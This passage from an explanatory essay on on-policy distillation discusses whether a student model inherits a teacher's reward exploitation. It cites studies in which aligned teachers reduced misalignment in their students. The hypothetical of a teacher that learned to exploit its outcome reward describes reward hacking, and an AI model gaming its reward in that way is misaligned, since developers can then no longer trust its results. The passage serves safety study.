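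The same concern applies to a teacher trained on outcome rewards, like the one that Thinking Machines' student matched. If that teacher had learned to exploit its reward, the student would probably have learned the same behaviour without receiving the reward. On-policy distillation would then have avoided further optimization of the outcome, but not the effects of the teacher's earlier optimization.

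Defenders can reply that confining this optimization to the teacher is still useful, because developers can test the teacher before anyone copies it. Good traits pass to the student too. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, all three methods reduced misalignment to near the original model's level. The choice of prompts also matters, as the lower rates after training on mathematics show. Developers could also use a teacher that never trained on outcome rewards, as Lin and colleagues did with translation models that had learned from human translations. However, the strongest results in mathematics and programming come from teachers trained on such rewards.
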